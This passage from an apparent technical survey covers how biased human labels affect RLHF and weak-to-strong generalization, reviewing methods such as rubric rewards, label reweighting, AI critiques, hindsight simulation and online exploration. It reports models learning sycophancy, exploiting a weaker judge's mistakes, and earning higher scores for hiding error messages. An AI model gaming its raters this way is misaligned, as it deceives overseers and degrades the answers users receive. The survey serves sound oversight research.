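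Gaebler and colleagues also fitted weights under sign constraints. Except for two items on political argument, desirable behaviours could have only zero or positive weights and undesirable ones only zero or negative weights. The rankings determined the size of each weight. The constraints stop a reward model from giving sycophancy a positive weight but don't ensure a negative one. If biased rankings imply a weight of 0.3 for sycophancy, the constraint would typically set it to 0, and some of the preference could reappear in the weights of behaviours that often accompany sycophancy.

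A separate experiment tested whether a rubric can keep a bias in the labels out of the trained models. The models recommended one of two jobs to a person, and the researchers flipped a growing share of the preference labels to match gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models passed the bias on to the models trained on them. With rubric rewards, the share of stereotyped recommendations changed little, even without sign constraints. The rubric has an item for treating people differently because of their gender but no item for which gender benefits, so the reward model had little ability to represent the stereotype.

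These results depend on which items the rubric lists. Gaebler and colleagues warn that optimisation may shift towards bad behaviour missing from the rubric. They applied fairly mild optimisation pressure, choosing from a fixed set of candidate answers instead of using reinforcement learning. The scorer can also misjudge a behaviour the rubric does list. For example, a model that has learned a false claim will give it a good score for accuracy.

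### Giving suspect labels less weight

Developers can also keep an ordinary reward model and reduce the influence of labels that look biased. Horter and colleagues multiply the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry formula by a rationality parameter β, much like Xing's attention multiplier. A label with a small β has little influence on the fitted reward. Developers usually use one value for all labels, but Horter and colleagues set it for each label:

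β = σ(k(θ − D))

D is a language model's estimate of the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the chosen answer, θ is a threshold, and k controls how sharply β falls as D rises past θ. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a label with D = 0.9 has a β of 0.02, and one with D = 0.1 has a β of 0.98.

In one experiment, Mistral-7B was trained on test questions with known answers, using three biased labels for every correct one. Before training, it answered correctly 42.4 per cent of the time. Training with the usual fixed β of 1 reduced this to 1.8 per cent, while training with label-specific weights raised it to 67.6 per cent. With five biased labels for every correct one, training with label-specific weights still resulted in 53.5 per cent accuracy.

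The method worked only when the language model could recognise the bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 points compared with the fixed weight for the 21 types of bias that the model detected more than 85 per cent of the time, but by at most 1 point for the four types that it detected less than 55 per cent of the time. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a detector gives each label a weight of 1 or 0 and is right with probability p. When three labels in four are biased, the correct labels outweigh the biased ones only if p/4 is greater than 3(1 − p)/4, so the detector must be right more than 75 per cent of the time.

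Horter and colleagues also used the known answers to set up the method. With 20 checked examples of each bias, they found the types for which the detector pointed in the wrong direction and reversed its scores for those. They chose k and θ by how well these values separated correct from biased choices. Developers with ordinary preference labels would need a checked sample to do the same. They would also have to deal with pairs in which neither answer, or both, contained a bias.

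A related correction uses information about the raters. If medical experts ask different questions than other raters and also prefer different answers, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend estimating preferences separately for each kind of rater. This requires a record of the relevant trait and some chance that each kind of rater judges every kind of answer. Assigning prompts to raters at random also removes the link between who asks and who judges. Neither method corrects a bias that every kind of rater shares.

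### Helping raters find errors

Developers can help raters make fewer mistakes instead of repairing the labels afterwards. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues trained language models to write critiques of summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws in summaries that others had written to mislead them.

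McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to code. People working with a model's critique caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, and far more than people without help. They also reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model alone.

A critic that invents flaws can lead raters to reject correct answers. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong, and a rater working alone catches 6 of them and accepts all the correct answers, making 14 mistakes. A critic then identifies the error in 12 of the 20 wrong answers but also invents errors in 16 of the 80 correct ones. If the rater believes every critique and still catches 30 per cent of the errors that the critic misses, the rater accepts about 6 wrong answers and rejects 16 correct ones, for about 22 mistakes. If the rater recognizes three quarters of the invented errors as false, the total falls to about 10. A critic therefore helps most when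 raters can check its objections more easily than they can find errors themselves.

Later evidence from scientific peer review is mixed. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial of AI-written reviews at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. Among 320 written survey responses, common praise was that the AI reviews caught technical mistakes human reviewers had overlooked, but respondents also complained of factual errors and misreadings. These are opinions, so they don't show how much more accurate the final judgements were.

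A feasibility study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) suggests that a detailed critique influences which issues human supervisors attend to. A rater who concentrates on the flaws a critique identifies may therefore spend less time looking for others.

Better tools can help people even without AI-written objections. *ExCritique* (2026) presents a visual interface for checking AI-generated explanations. In a controlled study with a short time limit, participants identified more problematic examples with it than with a baseline tool. People still make the judgements when they use such tools, so any gaps in their knowledge remain.

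A critic that resembles the model it checks may make the same mistakes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes AI help for Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate notes that add context to social media posts. It warns that AI assistants for raters could make the same errors as the AI models that write the notes, and suggests an adversarial process to expose flaws and fabricated evidence. Debate, in which AI models argue opposing sides before a judge, is another way to strengthen the rater. Saunders and colleagues found signs that even large models can recognize flaws that they can't or don't describe in critiques.

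### Rating after the consequences are known

Raters can judge some answers better once they know what happened next. In their simulated marketplace, Liang and colleagues tried a remedy called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which shows the rater a simulated outcome before asking for a judgement. Across three kinds of consultancy task and in experiments with people, assistants trained this way gave users better outcomes than those trained on immediate feedback, while satisfaction stayed high.

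The same remedy would work in Lang and colleagues' first software installation task, where a rater who saw only the log gave higher scores for suppressing error messages than for showing them. If the rater later learned whether the software worked and whether the user had seen a warning, the scores would equal the true averages, and training would favour showing the errors.

The accuracy of a simulation depends on the model that produces it. A simulated customer can discover that a television they bought lacks 8K resolution because the researchers wrote the product's features into the simulation. In a simulation of medical advice, a language model would have to predict whether the treatment worked, and it might wrongly predict success, as the assistant did. Liang and colleagues note that one simulated outcome may not be enough when advice has long, complicated consequences.

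Real outcomes avoid the simulator's errors but can take years to appear, and they depend on luck as well as the quality of the advice. Developers would need many outcomes to average out luck. They would also have to account for differences between users who follow the advice and users who don't.

### Errors that nobody involved can detect

Suppose 0.6 of the 1.5 bias towards the wrong answer B comes from confident wording, and the other 0.9 comes from a plausible false claim that no rater, expert or AI model detects. The methods can often correct for the wording, but most don't correct for the claim.

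| Method | Bias from confident wording (0.6) | Bias from the unrecognised false claim (0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted labels | Removed if the trusted raters ignore tone | Stays |
| Rubric rewards | Removed if an item covers overstated certainty | Stays |
| Label-specific weights | Reduced if the detector recognises the bias | Stays |
| Critiques | Reduced if the critic points out the tone | Stays |
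| Simulated outcomes | Reduced if they expose the error | Stays if the simulator accepts the claim |
| Real outcomes | Reduced if they expose the error | Reduced if they expose the error |

Removing the effect of the wording would be enough in this case, because B's label reward would fall from 1.5 to 0.9, below A's reward of 1. Training would then favour the correct answer even though nobody had noticed that B was wrong. If the wording accounted for only 0.4 of the bias, B would still be ahead at 1.1. Developers could penalise confident wording more heavily, but this would also lower the scores of correct answers whose confident wording is justified.

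Trusted labels cannot help with the false claim because the correction comes entirely from disagreement between the trusted raters and the others. If both groups accept the claim, the estimated bias is zero. Afrin and Shihab proved that scores cannot reveal an error shared by all judges, and their proof applies here too because experts who believe the claim are judges with the same error.

If every rater misses an error, only real outcomes can reveal it, and only if the error has observable consequences. Developers can correct the label when a program crashes or a treatment fails, but a false explanation of a historical event may never produce an outcome that contradicts it.

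## Can a model trained on biased labels surpass its raters?

Trusted labels, rubrics and real outcomes all bring in evidence from outside the biased labels. A capable model may already have some of this evidence. For example, a language model trained on many medical texts may represent the right answer to a question that its raters get wrong. Flawed labels then only need to teach it that developers want correct answers, and it may give them even where its raters would have made mistakes. If this happens reliably, rater bias doesn't limit how good a model can become.

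### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). To study how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, they used a small model in place of the people. Their experiment has three steps.

1. Fine-tune a small model, the weak teacher, on correct labels, and have it label a new set of examples.
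2. Fine-tune a large model, the student, on the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find the best result it could have reached.

They report the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

share recovered = (student − teacher) / (best result − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, the student 75 per cent and the copy trained on correct labels 90 per cent, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the copy. A student that only imitated its teacher would recover none of it.

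The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. The table shows what ordinary fine-tuning achieved.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions with two possible answers | Often above 50% for the largest students, and above 20% even with very weak teachers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, but sometimes above 40% when teacher and student were close in size |
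| Predicting the preference labels used to train ChatGPT | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% |

Student models outperformed their teachers in nearly every setting, but the results were weakest on predicting human preferences, the task closest to RLHF. The "correct" labels in that task were people's own choices, so a student that closed the whole performance gap would have become better at predicting human raters, including their biases. Complete success on this task therefore would not show that a model can surpass people.

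Burns and colleagues improved some of these results. On the language questions, they added a training term that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent. On the preference labels, they first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations without the preferences, which added 10 to 20 points. The share reached 30 to 40 per cent when they also stopped training at the best moment, but they needed correct labels to find it. No method worked in every setting.

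Another of their experiments suggests that weak labels can be useful even if the student's answers stay flawed. They used correct labels to train a linear classifier on a model's internal activations. The classifier was right 72 per cent of the time on an unaltered model and 78 per cent on a model already fine-tuned on weak labels. Full fine-tuning on correct labels reached 82 per cent. The weak labels had made the right answer easier to read from the activations, so developers may gain from combining many biased labels with some trusted ones.

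### Errors that the student can copy

A student that perfectly fits its teacher's labels reproduces every mistake in them. Burns and colleagues note that this should happen with unlimited data, and their students did copy some errors. On the preference labels, when the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the training data once. Students also agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, which is possible only if the students shared some of the teachers' mistakes. Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones.

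To find out which errors a student copies, the researchers varied the kind of error while keeping the teacher's accuracy the same. They trained simple classifiers on a model's internal features for a set of science questions. In one version, the teacher used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce the teacher's mistakes exactly, and it did little better than the teacher. In another version, the teacher's labels were the correct answers with some flipped at random, and the student became much more accurate than the labels.

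A third version combined the two by adding random flips to the labels of a teacher that used only some features. The student removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones, so its accuracy roughly matched the teacher's before the flips.

Burns and colleagues also flipped correct labels on the language questions in several patterns with the same overall error rate. The share of the gap recovered varied widely between patterns. When the wrong labels fell on the longest prompts, the student learned the errors much faster than it learned a real weak model's errors. A rater's preference for long or confident answers is probably also easy to learn, because length and tone are simple features of a text.

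### The misfit bound

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a result that explains how a student can beat its teacher. They measure the difference between two sets of predictions by its average square. The misfit is the difference between the trained student's predictions and the teacher's labels. Under their assumptions,

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

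The student must be able to represent the truth and must find the best possible fit to the teacher's labels across all inputs. The set of functions it can learn must also be convex, so that the average of any two functions in the set is also in the set. The set is convex when developers adjust only the last linear layer of a network.

The proof treats functions as points, with the average squared difference between two functions as their squared distance. The student is the point nearest the teacher in a convex set that contains the truth. The lines from the student to the teacher and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, since otherwise moving the student slightly towards the truth would keep it in the set and bring it closer to the teacher. In a triangle with such an angle, the square of the side opposite it is at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides. The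 teacher's squared distance from the truth is therefore at least the student's squared distance from the truth plus the squared distance between student and teacher, which is the bound.

The student therefore improves on the teacher only where it does not copy the teacher. Suppose an answer's true score is its correctness, c, and the teacher's label is c + 0.8p + 0.6q, where p measures persuasive wording and q is some other feature that sways the teacher. The three features are uncorrelated, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so the teacher's mean squared error is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. The table shows what three students would learn from unlimited labels.

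| Features the student can represent | What it learns | Misfit | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | c | 1.00 | 0 |
| Correctness and persuasive wording | c + 0.8p | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| All three | c + 0.8p + 0.6q | 0 | 1.00 |

The student model with the richest representations does worst because it can copy every error. A large language model learns from so much human writing that it probably represents persuasive wording well, so the bound gives almost no guarantee when raters are biased toward such wording.

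Several results relax these assumptions. Charikar and colleagues also cover a student that can only come close to the truth and sees a limited number of labels, which adds error terms to the bound. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the bound to other measures of error, including cross-entropy, the usual one for classification. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out that the classifiers people use in practice don't form convex sets. They prove a version that needs neither convexity nor a student that can represent the truth.

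The bound of Xu and colleagues contains a leftover term that disappears when the student's predictions match the average prediction of all the teachers that could have led to that student. The student then gains by averaging out whatever varies from one possible teacher to another, but it keeps any error they all share.

Several results show that a student can have too many weak labels or train on them for too long. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on a student's accuracy and concludes that developers should avoid excessive training on weak labels. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study linear models in which teacher and student learn in exactly the same way. The student beats the teacher only when it has enough labels to learn from but not so many that it inherits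 the teacher's errors. If the student has more features than the teacher, and enough of them, there is also a regime in which more labels help.

Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a 2025 study by Busbridge and colleagues that found a similar pattern in language models. The student's advantage eventually shrank towards zero as the number of teacher-labelled examples grew. Similarly, in the example of the persuasive answer B, a pessimistic algorithm did worse with 10,000 comparisons than with 10.

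### When the teacher's errors follow a pattern

A label can be wrong because the teacher relies on a feature that usually accompanies the right answer but doesn't determine it. Photographs of cows often show pasture, and photographs of camels often show desert, so a weak teacher may use the background to tell the animals apart. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analyse how such correlations affect a student. They divide the data into a typical majority and an atypical minority, such as cows in a desert. The teacher learns from data with one proportion of minority examples and then labels data with another.

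If the two shares are equal, the student always beats the teacher given enough labels. If they differ, the student can do worse than the teacher even with unlimited labels, and its advantage tends to shrink as the difference grows. In this model, both teacher and student could represent the truth, and the teacher makes mistakes because it learned from limited, noisy data. Raters who share a false belief would be a harder case.

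Liu, Dong and Lei also propose a remedy. After the usual training, they retrain the student on the examples it is most confident about, using a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. Across ten teacher–student pairs, this consistently beat ordinary training when the shares differed widely. It doesn't require marking which examples belong to the minority. But the student's confidence is useful only if it is lower for wrong labels, and a student that has fully learned a bias will be confident in it too.

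In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a weak image classifier only on ordinary photographs and used it to label corrupted ones. On 11 of 19 kinds of corruption, the stronger model trained on those labels was less accurate than the weak classifier.

Their own method, RAVEN, uses several weak teachers. The student first learns from examples on which all the teachers agree, then learns how much weight to give each teacher as it trains. The table compares RAVEN using three teachers with ordinary training on one teacher's labels. The image rows show accuracy, and the preference rows show how often GPT-4o, as judge, favoured the trained model's answers.

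| Task | Weak teacher | Ordinary student | RAVEN | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, familiar to the teacher | 54.9% | 66.8% | 67.9% | 74.5% |
| Images from new places, hospitals or periods | 45.6% | 46.8% | 51.5% | 81.2% |
| Preferences about harmlessness, familiar | 59.8% | 61.5% | 63.6% | 67.0% |
| Preferences about harmlessness, from a teacher trained on helpfulness | 59.8% | 61.4% | 64.0% | 67.0% |

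The ordinary student recovered about 61 per cent of the gap on the familiar images and about 2 per cent on average on the unfamiliar ones, where RAVEN recovered about 16 per cent. In the preference tests, ordinary training recovered a little over a fifth of the gap whether or not the teacher knew the material, although the test on unfamiliar material used three times as many labels.

RAVEN usually gave the most weight to the best teacher without seeing any correct answers, which it can do because the teachers differ in quality. Afrin and Shihab's result on judges applies here as well, since the teachers' labels would not reveal an error they all share. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that most of their teachers differed only in the random numbers used to train them, and that human annotators may be more diverse.

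### Learning which labels to trust

Developers could also discard the labels that are probably wrong. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) uses a dataset with known answers to train a small neural network to predict whether a weak teacher's label is correct. The network's input is the teacher's internal activation at the end of its answer, which can contain signs of an error that the answer doesn't show. The network then scores the teacher's labels on a different dataset of the same format, and the student is trained on the labels with the highest scores.

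For general knowledge, the network learned from one multiple-choice test and scored labels for five others. With a teacher from the Qwen3 family of open models, 98 per cent of the labels the network kept were correct. The table shows the accuracy of three students.

| Teacher (accuracy) and student | Student before training | Randomly chosen teacher labels | Most trusted teacher labels | Correct labels |
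|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: OLMo2-1B (43.1%), OLMo2-13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Knowledge: Qwen3-0.6B (52.6%), Qwen3-14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Mathematics: Qwen3-1.7B (4.3%), Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |

In the first row, the labels were nearly useless without the filter. In the other two, randomly chosen labels already gave most of the possible improvement. In all three rows the student was more accurate than its teacher before any training, so the experiment measures how much a weak teacher can improve a model that already surpasses it. In the knowledge test, students trained on trusted labels were statistically indistinguishable from those trained on correct labels in five of eight pairs, and significantly better in one.

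This is the strongest evidence that weak labels can be nearly as good as correct ones, but the trust function needs examples with known answers. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that it worked less well when moved to a new kind of task, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. It also needs the teacher's internal activations, which developers can read in a small model but not in a human rater.

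### Why an accurate teacher may not be a good one

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that the more accurate of two groups of raters can be the wrong one to train on, because the student inherits only the errors it can represent. The paper describes two cases in which the teachers' average squared error is 5. The student's error is 3 in one case, which is better than its teachers', and 6 in the other, which is worse.

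These figures would arise, for example, if the teacher's error had two parts, of sizes 4 and 1, and the student had an unavoidable error of 2 of its own. The student's total error would be 3 if it could copy only the smaller part and 6 if it could copy only the larger part.

Developers can't tell whether a student has surpassed its teacher without some correct labels. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the inputs, the teachers' labels and the trained students are identical and only the unknown truth differs. Training on the first teacher's labels raises the error by 1 in one situation and lowers it by 3 in the other. A method without correct labels must answer the same way in both, so it will be wrong at least half the time in at least one of them. Developers can't find out by comparing the teachers with one another either.

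A modest number of correct labels can be enough to answer this question. When developers choose how to weight several teachers, the number of correct labels they need depends on the number of teachers, not the number of features the student has. With five teachers, at most four quantities remain unknown. The theory covers students that learn linearly from fixed features under squared error, so it doesn't directly describe fine-tuning a whole language model.

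### How far the comparison with people holds

None of these experiments used people as the weak teachers, and people differ from small models in ways that probably make the problem harder. Raters lean towards confident wording and, in some settings, towards agreement with the user. A language model trained on human writing has had much more practice at predicting what people will say and approve of than at predicting the mistakes of a smaller model. Burns and colleagues call this a major difference between their set-up and the real problem, and warn that it may have made their results look too good. They suggest having young schoolchildren supervise today's strongest models as a check.

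Their tasks also had known answers, and people had discussed many of them online. The student's earlier training data may therefore have included the answers, or something close to them. A model that surpassed every human expert would have no human text to learn its best answers from, and weak labels might be worse at eliciting those answers.

Burns and colleagues offer one piece of evidence against this worry. They used AlexNet, an older image classifier, to label photographs for a newer model that had learned from images without any labels. AlexNet was right 56.6 per cent of the time, and the newer model trained on its labels was right 64.2 per cent of the time. The same model trained on correct labels reached 74.9 per cent. Training on AlexNet's labels therefore closed about 42 per cent of the gap between AlexNet and the model trained on correct labels, even though the newer model's pretraining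 had never included the names of the objects.

People can also label only the easy questions, which they can answer reliably, and hope the model generalizes to the hard ones. Burns and colleagues found that large models trained on easy examples often performed well in language tasks. They also trained chess models on correct solutions to easy puzzles only. These models improved on average and on puzzles somewhat harder than those in training, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before, and sometimes slightly worse. This matters because raters most need the model to surpass them on the hardest questions.

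Most of these experiments leave out the step in RLHF that trains a policy against the reward model. Burns and colleagues measured how well a student predicts preferences but did not train a policy to score highly on those predictions. In RLHF, this training pushes the policy toward answers the reward model overrates, so a reward model can be more accurate than its raters and still produce a policy that gives bad answers.

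For example, raters overrate the persuasive wrong answer B by 1.5, which puts it 0.5 ahead of the correct answer A. Suppose the reward model copies only part of that bias. The table shows how often the policy would give B at an optimisation pressure of 10, if it gave B 10 per cent of the time before training.

| Share of the raters' bias that the reward model drops | B's lead over A | Share of B after training |
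|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 94% |
| 10% | 0.35 | 79% |
| 30% | 0.05 | 15% |
| 50% | −0.25 | 1% |

The reward model is more accurate than the raters in the last three rows, but training makes the wrong answer rarer only in the last row. The reward model has to drop more than a third of the bias before A scores higher. With many possible answers, the policy would also move towards those whose bias the reward model had dropped least, so the average improvement over the raters would overstate how well the policy does.

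In a reinforcement learning experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the model surpassed the weaker AI judge that rated it, but only until it learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Jeon and colleagues also tested more than prediction in their preference tests, training the student's answers directly with DPO. But their teacher was a small model, and they scored the results with another AI model, which could share some of the same biases.

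## Does label bias or limited coverage set the ceiling?

Biased labels and missing labels can each prevent training from reaching the best policy. Developers need better raters or an outside reference if bias is the tighter limit, and labels on more kinds of answers if coverage is.

### Two ceilings

If raters labelled every possible answer an unlimited number of times, their choices would determine the label reward exactly, apart from a constant for each prompt, and training without a KL penalty would return the policy with the highest label reward. That policy's true reward is the rater ceiling. It depends on who the raters are and what they can see, and more labels from the same raters do not raise it.

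The data ceiling is the highest true reward that a method can guarantee from a given dataset when the raters are unbiased. Zhan and colleagues proved that a pessimistic algorithm with enough labels comes close to the best policy whose answers the dataset covers, so the data ceiling is roughly that policy's true reward. Labeling new kinds of answers can raise the ceiling.

Either label bias or limited coverage can set the lower ceiling. Suppose the running example, with the correct answer A and the persuasive wrong answer B, also has a better correct answer E, with a true reward of 1.3 and no bias. The starting model gives A, and the dataset has no labels on B or E. A pessimistic method keeps A, so the data ceiling is 1. With unlimited labels on all three answers, B has the highest label reward, so the rater ceiling is 0 and label bias sets the lower ceiling. If the bias towards B were 1.2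 instead of 1.5, E would have the highest label reward and the rater ceiling would be 1.3, so limited coverage would set the lower ceiling.

The argument that bias sets the ceiling has four premises:

1. Developers can buy coverage by having raters label the model's new answers.
2. More labels from the same raters do not remove their bias.
3. Raters make more errors as models become more capable than they are.
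4. Training finds those errors and moves the model towards them.

If all four conditions hold, enough spending will eventually solve the coverage problem, and rater error will then limit the model to performance increasingly far below what it could achieve.

### How poorly the labels cover a language model's answers

In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) prove a pessimistic guarantee that doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model. They treat training as a game in which a policy tries to produce answers that raters prefer to those of any rival policy. In their bound, the number of labels needed for a given shortfall still grows in proportion to a coverage coefficient.

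Ye and colleagues then consider how large this coefficient is likely to be in practice. In a 2022 study by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, RLHF made the trained model's answers on average more than e^25 (about 72 billion) times as likely as they had been under the starting model. At a ratio of 72 billion, an answer that the trained model almost always gives would appear about once in 72 billion answers from the starting model. Ye and colleagues also compared two of Google's open Gemma models on 15,000 prompts, treating the larger one as the source of training data for the smaller. The KL divergence between them averaged 456.4, which corresponds to a typical probability ratio of about 10^198.

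They conclude that the coefficient "probably explodes" in realistic cases, so developers can't expect to learn the best policy from labels collected in advance. Xiong and colleagues argue that methods without pessimism fare even worse, because they need labels spread over the whole space of prompts and answers to reach the best policy.

These figures exaggerate the problem because they compare the probabilities of exact texts. A divergence of 456 arises over a 400-token answer if each token is about three times as likely under one model as under the other, and many such differences are only in wording. The coefficient in the theorem concerns errors in predicted preferences, and the probability ratio is only an upper limit on it. In the example by Zhu and colleagues, labels on other answers covered an answer that raters never saw, because the answers shared features. Eisenstein and colleagues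 provide more direct evidence of poor coverage. They found that reward models that were equally accurate on familiar answers often disagreed about which of 16 new ones was best.

### Buying coverage with new labels

In online learning, developers collect labels during training, on answers from the current model. Ye and colleagues' online algorithm uses two policies. The main policy is the best one according to the labels so far. The algorithm chooses the second policy to produce answers whose comparison with the main policy's answers is most uncertain, and raters then compare the two policies' answers. Ye and colleagues prove that one of the resulting main policies comes close to the best possible. The number of labels this takes depends on how often new answers can reveal large errors in a preference model that fits all the earlier labels, not on how well the starting data covered the best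 policy.

Their experiment used a simpler version, in which the second policy was the best of four answers drawn from the main policy. A preference model built on Llama 3 supplied the labels. After three rounds, the online model won 78 per cent of comparisons with the best offline model, which was trained on a fixed dataset. The same preference model judged these comparisons, but GPT-4 also favoured the online model on a separate set of prompts. Against GPT-4's own answers, the online model won 17.7 per cent of the time and the offline one 9.4 per cent. Part of the gain may come from extra labels, since finding the best of four answers takes three comparisons and the offline method used one per prompt.

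*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, has since reported a much larger saving. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with a reward model that has 100 small additional networks, whose disagreement is used to measure uncertainty. For each prompt, the algorithm draws 16 answers and asks for a label on the pair whose outcome the networks disagree about most. In one example, the prompt asked whether a sentence was positive or negative, and the model's answers included "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." A label on that pair would teach nothing, so the algorithm chose a pair in which one answer was "positive" and the other "Neutral."

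With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched offline training on 200,000. Asghari and colleagues project that one million labels would match a billion offline ones, but they extrapolate this thousandfold gain from curves fitted to much smaller runs. The rater was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It also scored the results, so any bias it had learned from people would have counted as quality. The experiment measures how quickly a method approaches the ceiling set by the rater, but can't show how high that ceiling is.

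Online labelling has its own difficulties. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove that some established exploration methods keep requesting comparisons that do little to reduce the important uncertainties. In the worst cases, total loss grows linearly over exponentially long periods, so the policy hardly improves on average. Their scheme avoids this by requesting labels on the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy. Asghari and colleagues found that earlier online algorithms collapsed after a certain amount of training, and they had to add a small constant to the training signal to prevent it.

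These are algorithm design problems, and researchers are making progress on them. The premise that developers can buy coverage is therefore plausible, at least for prompts where people are willing and able to compare answers.

### Falling quality without rater bias

Experiments on over-optimisation support the opposite view, that limited data can set the ceiling. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) replaced human raters with a "gold-standard" reward model. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on its labels, then trained a policy to score highly on the proxy. The gold model's score defined the true reward, so the labels had no rater bias. Optimising the policy too far against the proxy still reduced the gold score.

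An invented case shows how this can happen. Ten per cent of the starting model's answers are good, with a true reward of 1, and one in 1,000 is of an odd kind, with a true reward of −1. The rest have a true reward of 0. No rater has labelled the odd kind, and the reward model wrongly scores it 2. The table shows the average true reward of the policy that the reweighting formula produces.

| Optimisation pressure | No labels on the odd answers | Ample unbiased labels on them |
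|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| 6 | −0.60 | 0.98 |

Without the extra labels, true reward rises and then collapses, while the average score the reward model assigns climbs from 0.10 to 1.79. Adding the labels prevents the collapse.

Gao and colleagues found a similar relationship between proxy and gold scores for reinforcement learning and best-of-N selection, although reinforcement learning required a larger KL divergence from the starting model to get the same effect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) found similar declines in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. Quality often began to fall during the first pass through the training data.

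More labels reduce over-optimisation, but the evidence doesn't show that they eliminate it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), summarising Gao and colleagues, reports that over-optimisation persisted with larger proxy models and more training data, though both reduced it. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes simulations, also with a gold-standard judge, that repeat the cycle of labelling and training. Over-optimisation shrank from one round to the next as the reward model became more accurate, but this improvement began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original model was the most robust choice, but it limited how far training could go.

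Some of the remaining error in these simulations may come from the limited capacity of the proxy reward model rather than from coverage. The gold model is usually much larger than the proxy, to imitate the complexity of human preferences, so the proxy may be unable to represent the gold reward however many labels it gets. This third limit would persist with unbiased raters and perfect coverage, though larger reward models can reduce it.

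True reward fell in these experiments even though the design set rater bias to zero, so falling true reward is not by itself a sign of rater bias. For the same reason, the experiments can't show whether label bias or limited coverage is the tighter limit in real systems.

### Can more labels remove bias?

Collecting more labels from the same raters doesn't remove their bias, because neither bias term in the decomposition of the true shortfall depends on the number of labels. Wrong labels can still be useful, since in some weak-to-strong experiments a strong model didn't reproduce some of its teacher's mistakes. Some biases also preserve the ranking of answers, so enough labels still identify the best one, although the lower bound of Ji and colleagues shows that this can be slow even with full coverage. Neither effect helps when raters consistently prefer a persuasive falsehood that the model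 can easily learn to imitate.

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, tries to establish a limit that holds for every training method. He treats the rater as a communication channel. A person wants something, forms a judgement about it and expresses the judgement as feedback, and each step can lose information. Suppose the person could want any of M different things, and acting on the wrong one costs at least ε + Δ on a scale from 0 to 1. (Here ε is the most that acting on the right one can cost, and Δ is the extra cost of a mistake.) If the feedback carries at most C units of information about which one it is, then

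average loss ≥ (ε + Δ) · (1 − (C + log 2) / log M)

whenever the right side is positive. With 1,024 possible wishes, a cost of 1 for each mistake and 3 bits of feedback, the average loss is at least 1 − (3 + 1)/10 = 0.6. With 9 bits or more, the bound is zero.

Cao concludes that, with C and M fixed, more labels can't cross this bound. The proof supports this only when the learner sees one feedback signal for each wish. If many labels concern the same wish, their information accumulates. A rater who prefers the better of two answers 73 per cent of the time supplies up to 0.16 bits per comparison, so 100 well-chosen comparisons could supply up to 16 bits, more than the 10 needed to pick out one wish in 1,024. Cao's companion upper bound allows for this growth, since its information term is proportional to the number of labels. The single-signal case fits a model that must guess what a new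 user wants from one piece of feedback, but RLHF usually pools many labels to learn one standard.

The bound would be a ceiling for RLHF if C measured the information in all the labels raters could ever give. Consistent bias can keep this total small because, by Xing's proof, no number of labels shows whether B is better than A or just overrated. Even then, Cao's formula is of little use. With two possibilities, its lower bound on the error rate is zero or less at every capacity, although a learner with no information would be wrong half the time on average.

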